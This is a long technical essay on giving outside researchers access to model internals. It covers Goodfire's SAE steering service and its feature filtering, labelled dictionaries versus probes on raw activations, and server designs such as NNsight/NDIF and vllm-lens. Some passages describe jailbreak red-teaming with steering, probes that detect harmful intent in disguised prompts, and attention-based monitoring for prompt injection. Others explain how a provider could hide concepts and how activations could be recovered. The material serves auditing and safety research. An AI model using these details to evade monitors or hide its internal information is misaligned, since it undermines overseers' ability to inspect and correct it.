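The tutorial showed two ways to change a feature. Pinning fixed it at a chosen value, as Anthropic's researchers usually did. Nudging, the default, probably added a fixed amount, although Goodfire described it as amplifying a feature where it is already present. Nudging a pirate feature by 0.6 made the model reply "Ahoy matey!" to "Hello. How are you?" The feature was presumably inactive on that prompt, so multiplying its value would have left it at zero.

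In its later reference, Goodfire described the set call as taking only a feature and a number, typically between −1 and 1, but did not give the number's unit. On the preview website, the upper limit had been the feature's highest value in the examples used for labelling, and the lower limit had been the negative of that value. If Ember kept this scale, 0.5 meant half the maximum, whereas some of Anthropic's experiments used 5 or 10 times the maximum. A researcher would need to know the unit to repeat an Ember experiment with other software.

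Goodfire let users block a feature by setting its value below zero, although an SAE like Goodfire's never produces negative values itself. A negative value pushes the activation away from the concept, which goes further than switching the feature off.

### What Goodfire withheld

McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company removed features related to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Goodfire also filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers could email the company to request the removed features.

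Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. Both figures include dead features, which never activate, so the share removed for safety could be much smaller. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which appeared in the conversations used for training.

With this filter, an auditor whose search for deception found nothing would have had trouble telling whether the model had no such feature, the SAE had missed it, or Goodfire had removed it. The filter may also have missed some features it was meant to remove. Goodfire often found "echo" features, which are active on similar inputs, so removing one could leave a near-copy with a vaguer label.

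The filter offered little protection, since anyone could download Llama and train another SAE on it. Goodfire argued that SAEs for open models of that time didn't meaningfully increase risks such as biological weapons, because the models weren't capable enough. The developer of a much stronger closed model couldn't rely on that argument.

### Where steering and labels failed

Goodfire openly reported that steering could make a model's answers less accurate. In one test, it asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a pirate feature. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6, most facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and some measurements were in nautical units. At 1.4, every factual claim was false.

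Claude rated the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style, and still gave high scores at 1.4. Goodfire had used similar ratings to judge how well its published SAEs steered, so those ratings could have missed the same kind of damage. One question and one feature can't show how common the damage is, but the useful range was narrow in this case, with the style complete at 0.5 and the first error appearing by 0.6.

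Some features steered the model easily, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suspected that the model spreads some concepts over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then capture only part of the concept, and later layers would add the rest after the edit. Because of echo features, preventing a behaviour often meant turning down several features, although turning up one was usually enough to produce it.

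Claude wrote the feature labels from passages that activated each feature, and the labels were weakest for some of the most influential features. Many of the most influential features are active on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude tended to describe the token and miss the information the feature carried about the surrounding text. In Goodfire's tests, the labels still helped a language model tell similar features apart. Those tests checked what activates a feature but didn't cover what happens when someone turns it up. Ronge and colleagues found misleading labels in a different set of SAEs for Llama 3.1.

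A single SAE also can't suit every use. Goodfire found that steering worked best with a relatively small SAE near the middle of the model, with few features active at once. It expected classifiers to do better with larger SAEs at earlier or later layers, depending on the task, but Ember used the same SAE for both. The SAEs failed to reconstruct activations completely, and Goodfire didn't know whether this came from the design of SAEs or from something more ordinary. Early evidence suggested that making them bigger wouldn't be enough to fix it.

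In a February 2026 interview with Latent Space, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said that probes on raw activations often detected things like hallucinations or harmful intent better than classifiers on SAE features. Ember didn't return raw activations, so its users couldn't train such probes through the service. They could run Llama themselves to get the activations, but researchers using a similar service for a closed model couldn't do the same.

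### Did it work better than a prompt?

Users who didn't want to choose features could describe a behaviour, such as "be funny", and let a tool called Auto Steer pick the features and their strengths. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a week-long project posted on LessWrong, compared Auto Steer with other methods on both of Ember's models. It tested ten behaviours with 30 prompts each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 1 to 5 for behaviour and coherence.

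| Method | Behaviour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the description to the prompt | As strong as steering alone, or stronger | About the same as without steering |
| Auto Steer | Weaker than or equal to prompting | About 0.6 points lower |
| Llama 3.3 70B picks three features from a search | Better than Auto Steer on the 70B model | Lower than prompting, but better than Auto Steer on the 70B model |
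| Prompt plus Auto Steer | Strongest, by about 0.4 points | Lower, as with Auto Steer alone |

The result for the combined method partly supports Goodfire's claim that steering can add something to a prompt, but the gain in the intended behaviour was smaller than the loss in coherence. In one failure, a model steered to be more creative got stuck repeating words such as "ideas" and "creative". The author chose the behaviours arbitrarily and treats the numbers as rough indications. The tests were run in January 2025 on a version of the software that Goodfire later updated.

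These were mostly changes of style, which prompts handle well. Goodfire also tried steering as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A rule turned up the model's refusal feature when it detected features typical of jailbreaks. Goodfire reported much greater resistance on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests, without extra cost or loss of performance. A full test would also need ordinary questions, to measure how often such a rule makes a model refuse harmless requests.

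### Who used it

For the 2024 preview, Goodfire worked with the AI testing company Haize Labs on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Turning features up or down can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't, and Goodfire hoped it would also reveal hidden abilities. A successful attack that uses steering shows that the model can produce harmful text, but not that a user could get that text with prompts alone. To show that, the red-teamer still has to find a prompt that has the same effect.

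Goodfire named Apollo Research as another early partner and said its partners were using Ember to improve results on safety benchmarks, study scientific models and examine how models handle personal data. It didn't say which partner was doing what.

The best-documented user is Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, which used Goodfire's technology to find personal data in messages to its chatbot. According to Latent Space, the system had to work in English and Japanese and mark the exact tokens to remove. Rakuten couldn't train it on its customers' real data, so the team trained it on made-up examples and tested it on real ones. The SAE features did prove useful here. Deng thinks this was because the training data was noisy, and says probes on raw activations did better where the data was good.

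Rakuten only read the features and didn't steer the model with them. Bissell demonstrated both reading and steering in 2025. He gave a Llama model his email address and told it to keep the address secret, but the model revealed it when he asked. He selected the word "confidential" in the model's earlier reply and found a feature for sensitive information. After he raised the feature by about 60%, the model refused. AI Engineer notes that one refusal doesn't establish a reliable safeguard. In this demonstration, seeing the features let Bissell find a relevant one in the failed conversation instead of guessing from labels.

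### After February 2026

In February 2026, Goodfire added a note to its earlier posts that it had deprecated its "SAE demo interface and API". Deprecating a product usually means that the company has stopped supporting it and may remove it. Goodfire gave no reason.

In her interview that month, Deng said that steering with the first API had worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning, so the company had gone back to researching better methods. She was explaining how Goodfire chooses its research, not why it ended the service. The company hadn't given up on steering. In the same interview, Bissell strengthened a feature for Gen Z slang in Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, while the model was looking for a bug in a large code base. The model switched to slang and kept using its tools.

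Goodfire now offers Silico, a platform with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire invites customers to request access. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives a price of $1,000 per user per month for businesses and says research projects staffed by Goodfire can easily cost over a million dollars.

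Ember's users can still download both SAEs, without the features that Goodfire removed. The feature labels are harder to replace, because Goodfire had directed users to Ember to explore them. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* lets visitors browse and search explanations of the larger SAE's features, but the site hasn't enabled running the model, so visitors can't steer it there.

To continue an experiment from Ember, a researcher has to run Llama on their own hardware, and the larger model has about 140 GB of weights. Users could save their variants as small files listing features and strengths, but these files don't contain the model or the SAE. Even with both, the researcher would have to match each feature to a direction in the published SAE and work out what a strength of 0.5 meant in Ember.

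## Should developers serve labelled features or raw activations?

Researchers can't download a closed model's weights to get whatever a service like Ember leaves out. A developer that served only a dictionary of labelled features would decide which concepts outsiders could look for. Raw activations would let researchers choose for themselves, but they would have to do most of the work of finding those concepts.

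### What the researcher gets

The researcher sends text to either kind of service. A dictionary service returns the labels and values of the features active on each token, and an activation service returns the raw activation vectors.

A dictionary's output is much smaller than the raw activation. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features per token on average. At 4 bytes for a feature's ID and 2 for its value, that is less than 1.8 KB per token on average, compared with 16 KB for an activation of 8,192 numbers. Sending only the ten most active features would take 60 bytes per token.

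| | Labelled dictionary | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Data per token at one layer | Up to about 1.8 KB | 16 KB |
| Skill needed | Choosing prompts and reading labels | Building a dataset, training a probe and ruling out accidental cues |
| What the researcher can find | Concepts in the dictionary, including unexpected ones | Any concept that the layer encodes and the researcher has examples of |
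| What the provider can hide | Single features, without leaving a trace | Whole layers or prompts; single directions, but this leaves a trace |
| What the provider can get wrong | Features, labels and reconstruction | Little beyond the layer number or scaling |

A provider could try to hide a concept in raw activations by removing its direction from every vector. Unless the provider also added noise, a researcher with enough vectors could detect the removal, because the vectors would not vary along that direction.

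### The case for a dictionary

Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary saves work when researchers need many directions, because Anthropic trains it only once. A researcher can then find a relevant feature with one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a probe needs a new set of examples for every concept. When the team built directions from only a few examples, they couldn't tell what any direction represented from the text that activated it most.

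Researchers can also use a dictionary to find concepts they wouldn't have thought to train a probe for. For example, Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that a feature for internal conflict would be active when Claude claimed to forget a word.

Labelled features have also helped researchers find faults in their data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes two examples. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the most useful feature for telling the two apart responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar suggested that many labels were wrong, and a panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of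 the labels in a sample. On the mislabelled sentences, this single feature was more accurate than a probe on raw activations. However, the paper also found that ordinary probes could have revealed both faults.

Developers have their own reasons to prefer dictionaries. They can withhold certain features, such as the one related to biological weapons that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude, and serve the rest. They can also return feature values without the directions, so that researchers can't rebuild the activations or count the numbers in each one.

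### Feature browsers for Claude and GPT-4

The most limited form of dictionary access is a website where visitors can look at features but can't run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both published one in 2024.

Anthropic's feature browser covers the version of Claude 3 Sonnet released in March 2024. Each feature has a page of passages that activate it, with the active tokens highlighted. Visitors can also explore a map that places features with similar directions close together. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and features for tourist attractions elsewhere are further away.

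In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. OpenAI released SAEs for open models but only a browser for GPT-4's features. It says in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that many features are hard to interpret and that it has no good way to check whether an interpretation is right.

Visitors can judge whether the passages fit a feature's label, but they can't submit a conversation in which the model misbehaved and see which features were active. They also can't see passages where a feature should have been active but wasn't. Templeton and colleagues found such failures hard to measure even with full access. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature in Gemma 2 9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly but wasn't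 active at all on the French translation. A browser showing only its strongest English examples would have made it look reliable.

The provider can also filter what a feature browser shows. Templeton and colleagues, for example, described a general feature for harmful content but didn't link to its examples because they were unpleasant. A browser is still useful for choosing which features to request from a fuller service.

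### What dictionaries lose

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with its SAE's reconstructions of them, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. A researcher who studied GPT-4 only through the SAE's features would in effect be studying a much weaker model.

Some concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended on how often it appeared in the training data. The threshold was roughly one mention per N tokens, where N is the number of features that ever become active. N was about 12 million for the largest dictionary. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion active features. This seriously limits auditors, who often look for rare problems.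 The reconstruction may still represent the concept as a combination of features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City, but nobody could find it by searching the labels.

A larger dictionary can also lose general concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. If the model's behaviour depends on the general category, the researcher has to combine the separate features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested single features from dictionaries of different sizes as classifiers on eight datasets. The effect of size on accuracy was complicated and depended on the dataset, so a provider can't solve the problem by choosing one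 size.

Labels are another source of error. One feature in Gemma 2 9B separated places in Italy from places elsewhere almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

Average scores can make a dictionary's labels look better than they are. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the usual average counts every feature equally, however often it is active. Suppose 99 features have clear meanings and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while one unclear feature is active on 90%. The average score would be excellent, since 99% of the features are clear. But in 1,000 tokens, a user would see the clear features about 99 times in total and the unclear one about 900 times.

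### Would a bad dictionary look bad?

A provider might publish scores to show that its dictionary is good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores can be trusted. They trained four types of SAE on artificial activations of 100 numbers each. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200, some of which appeared much more often than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

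Nobody knows the true directions in real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network was fixed at random values or kept close to them. If the usual scores measure what an SAE has learned, these versions should score much worse.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
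| Classification with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is less damaging than the word "random" makes it sound. In one version, each direction could move during training until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, the learned part accounts for 36% of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²), and the whole direction's cosine similarity with some other, useful direction could be 0.6. That is a lot of learning in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Still, the comparison shows that good scores on the standard tests don't prove that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

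There may also be no single correct dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers don't know whether the directions an SAE learns allow only one way of breaking an activation into features. Two providers could therefore publish different dictionaries for the same model without either making a mistake.

### Probes against features

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of features and raw activations. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page, and used activations from Gemma 2 9B. For the features, they trained a classifier on up to 128 that differed most between the two classes. For the raw activations, they used five standard methods, including the simple probe described earlier.

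Features beat the raw activations on only 2.2% of the tasks. The team had expected features to help when data was scarce or unreliable, so they repeated the tests with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes and with some of the labels flipped. Adding SAE classifiers to a researcher's set of methods gave no meaningful improvement when examples were few or classes were unequal. When labels were flipped, the SAE classifiers did worse than an ordinary probe.

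An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for features. It used one dataset and took each feature's highest value across all tokens, rather than its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method on 60 tasks, features outperformed raw activations 19.6% of the time. When they also combined information from the raw activations across tokens in a suitable way, the figure fell to 8.7%.

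These results weaken, at least for classification, the claim that dictionaries help researchers who have few examples. But Templeton and colleagues made that claim about understanding and steering a model, and Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test either.

### Looking for a concept that isn't listed

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model recognises that a user intends harm. They search the provider's dictionary for "harmful intent" and find nothing. In a toy model, activations have three numbers, and the model stores harmful intent in the third. The dictionary has two features, labelled "household chemicals" and "personal messages", with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no biases or thresholds, so neither feature's value depends on the third number.

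| Prompt | Activation | Household chemicals | Personal messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix? | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Which cleaning products could I mix to hurt my neighbour? | (3, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Write a birthday message to my ex | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Write a threatening message to my ex | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 3 |

The dictionary returns the same values for the harmful and harmless prompt in each pair, so no classifier trained on those values could tell them apart. A probe on the raw activations could easily do so:

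```
p = sigmoid(10 × third number − 5)
harmless:  sigmoid(−5) ≈ 0.01
harmful:   sigmoid(5)  ≈ 0.99
```

The dictionary still scores well on reconstruction. The average squared error is 0.5 and the average squared distance from the mean is 4.75. The dictionary therefore explains 1 − 0.5/4.75, or about 89%, of the variance, but all the information about harmful intent is in the remaining 11%.

Now suppose the provider did train a third feature, (0, 0, 1), but removed it before launch. The researcher would get the same table and, as with Ember's filter, couldn't tell from the dictionary why the feature was missing. A successful probe would at least show that the model's activations contain the information.

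Smith and colleagues ran a version of this search on Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks. They then tested on different jailbreaks and on prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

| Classifier | Training prompts | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
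| One SAE feature | Failed to fit them | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted them | Clearly worse than the probe |

A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse on the new prompts than one trained on the raw activations. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harmful intent, as in the toy example, although nobody had filtered it. Smith and colleagues don't know whether the SAE missed a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many concepts. Either way, a service that offered only the dictionary would have left the researcher with a worse detector.

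This test needs little raw data. Using only activations from the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well as the best method, so one activation per prompt is enough, or about 29 MB for this model (4,046 × 3,584 × 2 bytes). A researcher with a specific suspicion would therefore gain more from a few thousand activations than from a dictionary of millions of features.

But a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. The harmful and harmless prompts originally came from different sources and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues noticed this by looking at SAE features, which were poor detectors themselves, and corrected it before the comparison. Without that correction, the probe might have learned to detect brackets instead of harmful content.

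### When the model changes

A dictionary is made for one version of a model, and an update may leave its features or labels slightly wrong. The closest evidence on how much this matters is about new kinds of text, not updated models. Smith and colleagues originally used SAEs trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary documents rather than on its own conversations. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap between SAE features and raw activations on new prompts.

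An old probe can fail after an update too, but it is much easier to replace. The researcher sends the same few thousand prompts to the new version and refits the probe, which takes minutes. The provider would have to retrain the SAE on up to billions of tokens, relabel its features and repeat any filtering. If the features are numbered differently in the new dictionary, saved experiments will also stop working. After each update, a provider could at least report how much of the variance the old dictionary still explains, but as the toy example shows, a particular concept can be lost even when that figure is high.

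### Between the two

A developer could offer more than a filtered dictionary without releasing activations freely. Four designs are worth comparing.

| Design | Can researchers find unlisted concepts? | Does the provider's filter still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary plus error term | Yes, if the error includes them | Depends on how the server computes the error |
| Probes trained by the provider | Yes, with labelled examples | Only if the provider refuses requests |
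| Directions supplied by the researcher | Yes, if they can get a direction | No |
| Dictionary checked by an auditor | The auditor can, but ordinary users can't | Yes, but the auditor can measure its effects |

Returning the error e along with the dictionary features would give researchers the information that the SAE missed. It would also remove most of the dictionary's advantages for the provider, because e contains as many numbers as the raw activation, and anyone who also has the feature directions could recover that activation exactly.

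If the provider has removed features, it has to decide whether to calculate the error by subtracting all the features or only those it offers. In the toy example, subtracting only the two it offers leaves (0, 0, 1) for the harmful prompts, which exposes the removed concept. Subtracting all three leaves (0, 0, 0), so nothing the researcher receives contains the concept. A safer compromise is to return only the length of the error, a single number per token, which shows where the dictionary is least reliable without identifying the missing concept.

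**The provider can train probes for the researcher.** The researcher uploads labelled examples, and the server collects the activations, fits a probe and returns a score for each new prompt. This would have worked in both the toy example and the harmful-intent experiment. The method doesn't require an SAE, and the activations never leave the server.

The researcher can't inspect the activations for accidental cues, so the service should run some controls automatically. It could follow *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares a probe on the full activation with probes on the activation without its largest component of variation, on that component alone, and on 20 randomly chosen active features. If random features do nearly as well, the probe's success is weak evidence that it detects a specific concept. Shuffling the labels would be another easy check. One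 drawback for auditors is that the developer can tell from their labelled examples exactly what they are looking for.

**Directions supplied by the researcher.** The researcher sends a vector, and the server either steers with it or reports how strongly each activation points along it. Simple steering can be very effective. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detected that it was being tested, in which steering worked better than more complex methods.

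The researcher first needs a direction, and one computed on an open model generally won't work on a closed one. The server could compute the direction from two sets of prompts and store it under a name, so the researcher can use it without seeing it.

Letting researchers measure activations along any vector they like amounts to giving them the activations. For the activation (3, 1) from the first toy SAE:

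```
along (1, 0):  3
along (0, 1):  1
```

A developer who can measure an activation vector along any chosen direction can recover the whole vector. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, this would take 8,192 measurements along independent directions, which a program could request automatically. A provider that wants to keep activations private has to limit the number of directions per token or accept only directions computed on its own server. A service that offers only steering and returns only text doesn't have this problem.

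A provider could give most users only its feature dictionary and have an independent auditor check it. The auditor would also get the SAE itself and a sample of, say, 100,000 raw activations. The auditor should choose the prompts, since the provider could otherwise pick text on which its dictionary does well.

The auditor could then train probes for a list of important concepts, once on the activations and once on the features. A concept that only the activation probe can detect is missing from the dictionary or was filtered out. The auditor would need to see the unfiltered dictionary to tell which. They could also test labels on text they had written themselves, including translations, which would have exposed the "living rooms" feature. They should weight label quality by how often each feature is active.

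The comparison with partly random SAEs would be harder to include. Korznikov and colleagues trained each one on 500 million tokens, far more than the auditor's sample. Training took about 12 hours on one A100, an older data-centre processor, for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The provider would have to train the partly random SAE itself, following the auditor's instructions, and would need much more computing power for a frontier model.

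## Should researchers call fixed operations or submit code?

A developer that agrees to expose activations or features must also decide who writes the code that works on them. It can offer fixed operations, where the developer defines each computation and the researcher only fills in details such as the prompt and the layer. Or it can accept intervention code, a program the researcher writes that runs alongside the model and reads or changes its activations. Researchers can do more with their own code, but the developer must run an outsider's program on the machines that hold the weights.

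### One experiment in both designs

Take activation patching with Nanda's two prompts about John and Mary, on the 80-layer model from the earlier calculations, where patching every layer and token takes about 1,200 runs. Suppose a fixed service has one call that returns activations and another that adds a vector while the model runs. With invented names for the calls, the researcher's program looks like this:

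```
clean     = read(clean_prompt, all layers, all tokens)
corrupted = read(corrupted_prompt, all layers, all tokens)

for each layer and token:
    change = clean[layer, token] − corrupted[layer, token]
    reply  = run(corrupted_prompt, add change at this layer and token)
    score[layer, token] = reply.logit("Mary") − reply.logit("John")
```

The loop runs on the researcher's computer, which sends 1,202 requests, downloads about 39 MB of activations and uploads about 20 MB of vectors. If the researcher submits code instead, the loop runs on the server:

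```
run clean_prompt and keep the output of every layer
for each layer and token:
    run corrupted_prompt, replacing this activation with the clean one
    score[layer, token] = logit("Mary") − logit("John")
return score
```

Submitting code takes one request, and the server sends back only 1,200 numbers, less than 5 KB. The model still has to run about 1,200 times, so this saves network traffic but hardly any computing.

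The provider could save the same traffic with a third fixed operation that takes two prompts and two possible answers and returns the whole grid of scores. But that operation wouldn't let a researcher patch two tokens at once, or patch only the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction. Either change takes a line or two in submitted code, while a researcher using fixed operations has to go back to sending separate requests or ask the provider for a new operation.

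Still, with only reading and adding, a researcher can change one activation in a known prompt using any formula they like, because they can download the activations and calculate the change on their own computer. This gets harder when one change depends on the effects of another. Suppose they patch layer 10 and then want to undo that patch's effect on layer 40. They have to run the model with the first change, download layer 40, calculate the second change, and run the model again with both. Every dependent step adds another round of requests, whereas submitted code can handle all the steps in one run.

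### How NNsight turns a program into a graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a system in which researchers submit code. Researchers use NNsight, a Python library on their own computers, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs the experiments.

In one of their examples, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Louvre. The researcher copies one activation from the first prompt into the second, and the model places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The experiment goes through five steps:

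1. **NNsight records the program.** The researcher writes ordinary code inside a marked block, but nothing runs yet. NNsight supplies placeholders instead of activations and records each operation on them. The result is an intervention graph, which lists the operations and the values that pass between them.
2. **NNsight checks the graph for mistakes.** It can work out the size and type of every value without loading the model, so the researcher can find many errors before sending anything.
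3. **The server checks the request.** NNsight sends the graph as text. NDIF accepts only operations on a list of permitted ones and gives users no direct access to the weights.
4. **The server runs the graph beside the model.** When the model reaches a layer named in the graph, the server carries out the operations for that layer, then lets the model continue from the changed activation.
5. **The server returns the saved values.** The researcher marks the values they want. The server deletes the others as soon as no remaining operation needs them.

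For the Louvre experiment, the graph amounts to this:

```
get   output of layer 5, last token of "Colosseum"
set   output of layer 5, last token of "Louvre"
get   logits
save  logits
```

Each "get" reads a value from the model's computation, and each "set" writes one back. The graph can't contain a cycle. For example, a researcher can't read layer 20 and use the result to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

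A very large model is spread over many processors, so a complete activation may be split among them. NDIF assembles the pieces before running the researcher's operations and splits the result again afterwards. The researcher's program is the same whether the model fits on one processor or needs dozens. The same program also runs on the researcher's own computer, except for a setting that tells NNsight to run it remotely.

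Researchers can request gradients, train a probe on the server, or train a small add-on to the model without changing the original weights. They can also group several runs into a session and send it to the server as one request, as they would for the John-and-Mary experiment. Later runs can then use earlier results without researchers downloading them first.

*NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, argues that this is probably the right kind of interface for open models of 500 billion parameters or more, which most people would find inconvenient to run themselves. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, the service is free and hosts several open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

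### What NDIF's speed tests show

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared running an experiment on NDIF with running it on a computing node reserved for one researcher. They patched one batch of 32 prompts of the same kind as the sentence about John and Mary. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Model | Own node, loading the model | Own node, patching | NDIF, setup | NDIF, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
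| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Patching was slower on NDIF than on a private node for every model tested, because the request and the results have to travel over the network. But NDIF keeps its models loaded, which saves time at the start. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, NDIF saves about 43 seconds on loading but takes about 0.4 seconds longer per batch, so the private node is faster overall after about 114 batches. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it is faster after about eight.

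Someone running a long experiment on their own hardware would therefore finish sooner without NDIF. But most academics don't have a spare node with four H100s, and nobody outside the developer could load a closed model's weights. For an internals API, the useful result is that remote patching takes seconds.

NDIF's users share one loaded copy of each model, but the version in the paper runs their requests one after another. In tests with up to 100 simulated users, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. Long jobs make the delays worse. At the private node's speed in the table, the 1,200 patches from the John-and-Mary experiment would occupy the 70-billion-parameter model for over a minute (38 batches at 2 seconds each), and everyone else would presumably have to wait. The team planned to combine several users' requests into one batch.

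### Bau's proposal for closed models

NDIF has so far shown that researchers can work on open models this way. In his 2024 memo, Bau proposed extending the approach to closed models through a network of providers using the same interface. Some providers would add technical protection against theft of the weights, and others would be neutral third parties trusted by both the model's developer and its users. NDIF, which is funded by the National Science Foundation, would be the first neutral host. The same standards could later support safety audits.

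The main technical protection would be a limit on how much data can leave the servers. Researchers can run their calculations on those servers and download very little, as in the John-and-Mary example. Bau thinks the limit could be so low that stealing a very large model would take months or years, even with all users' bandwidth combined, and a watchful provider would notice. Submitted code has an advantage here over a service for downloading activations, where an ordinary SAE project could need terabytes.

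Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also say that companies could technically support their system while keeping weights secret, and they encourage commercial providers to consider doing so. A neutral host would need a copy of the weights, which would give attackers a second place to steal them from. The developer could avoid this by running the team's freely available server software itself.

Another advantage, according to Bau, is that a host could update models automatically when someone discovers a risk. But researchers need stable versions, so the host would also have to keep each old version available, at least to trusted users.

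### Fixed options in ordinary serving software

Some of the software that companies use to serve models already offers fixed operations. SGLang, an open-source server, can return hidden states, another name for activations, along with the text. The vLLM plug-ins mentioned earlier work similarly. With the UK AI Security Institute's *vllm-lens*, a user can add two settings to an ordinary request and doesn't submit any code. One setting lists the layers to read, and the other gives any steering vectors, with the layers, tokens and strength for each.

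These two options would be enough to run the first version of the John-and-Mary experiment, but they cover only the residual stream.

The plug-in also handles several users at once. A server like vLLM saves time by processing many requests together. Suppose three users' prompts have 4, 7 and 3 tokens. The server may join them into one block of 14 rows, with one row per token. If the second user asked for steering, the plug-in has to add the steering vector only to rows 5 to 11. It looks up where each request begins and ends so that it can change the right rows and send any activations back to the right user. One user can therefore steer the model while another reads activations and a third just generates text.

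In a speed test by its developers, *vllm-lens* saved the activation of every token at one layer while the 30-billion-parameter OPT model generated 1,000 answers. This took about 20% longer than generating the text alone. The plug-in was 8 times as fast as the standard Transformers library and 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM.

The speed gap with NNsight probably has little to do with fixed operations. In a preliminary test, a newer version of NNsight matched the plug-in on one processor and took 1.9 times as long on four. The developers tuned their own tool on the cluster they used for the comparison and didn't test NNsight's remote service. So the tests show that reading activations can add little overhead, but they don't give a reason to prefer fixed operations.

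A less obvious strength of the fixed design is that it can handle very large models. *vllm-lens* ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100s. A developer could expect similar software to work on models of that size.

A developer may also want fixed hooks for its own purposes. In *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), Ko and Chen suggest using their plug-in to monitor a model while it runs. One method checks selected attention patterns for signs of prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains new instructions for the model. This method uses evidence from the model's own computation, whereas many safeguards use a second model to inspect the input and output. A company that had already built such monitoring could offer researchers the same readings with less extra work.

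### Tinker

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models through fixed operations. The customer's program runs on their own computer and calls a few operations that compute gradients for a batch of examples, update the weights, save the result and generate text. The servers holding the weights never run the customer's code.

A service like this can even support a loss function that the provider has never seen. The server sends the log probabilities to the customer's computer, which calculates how much the loss would change with each one and sends those numbers back. The server then uses them to continue the backward pass. One exchange is enough for a whole batch because the loss comes after the last layer. But an intervention on activations happens in the middle of the model, and may require another exchange for every token the model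 writes.

### Waiting for the researcher's computer

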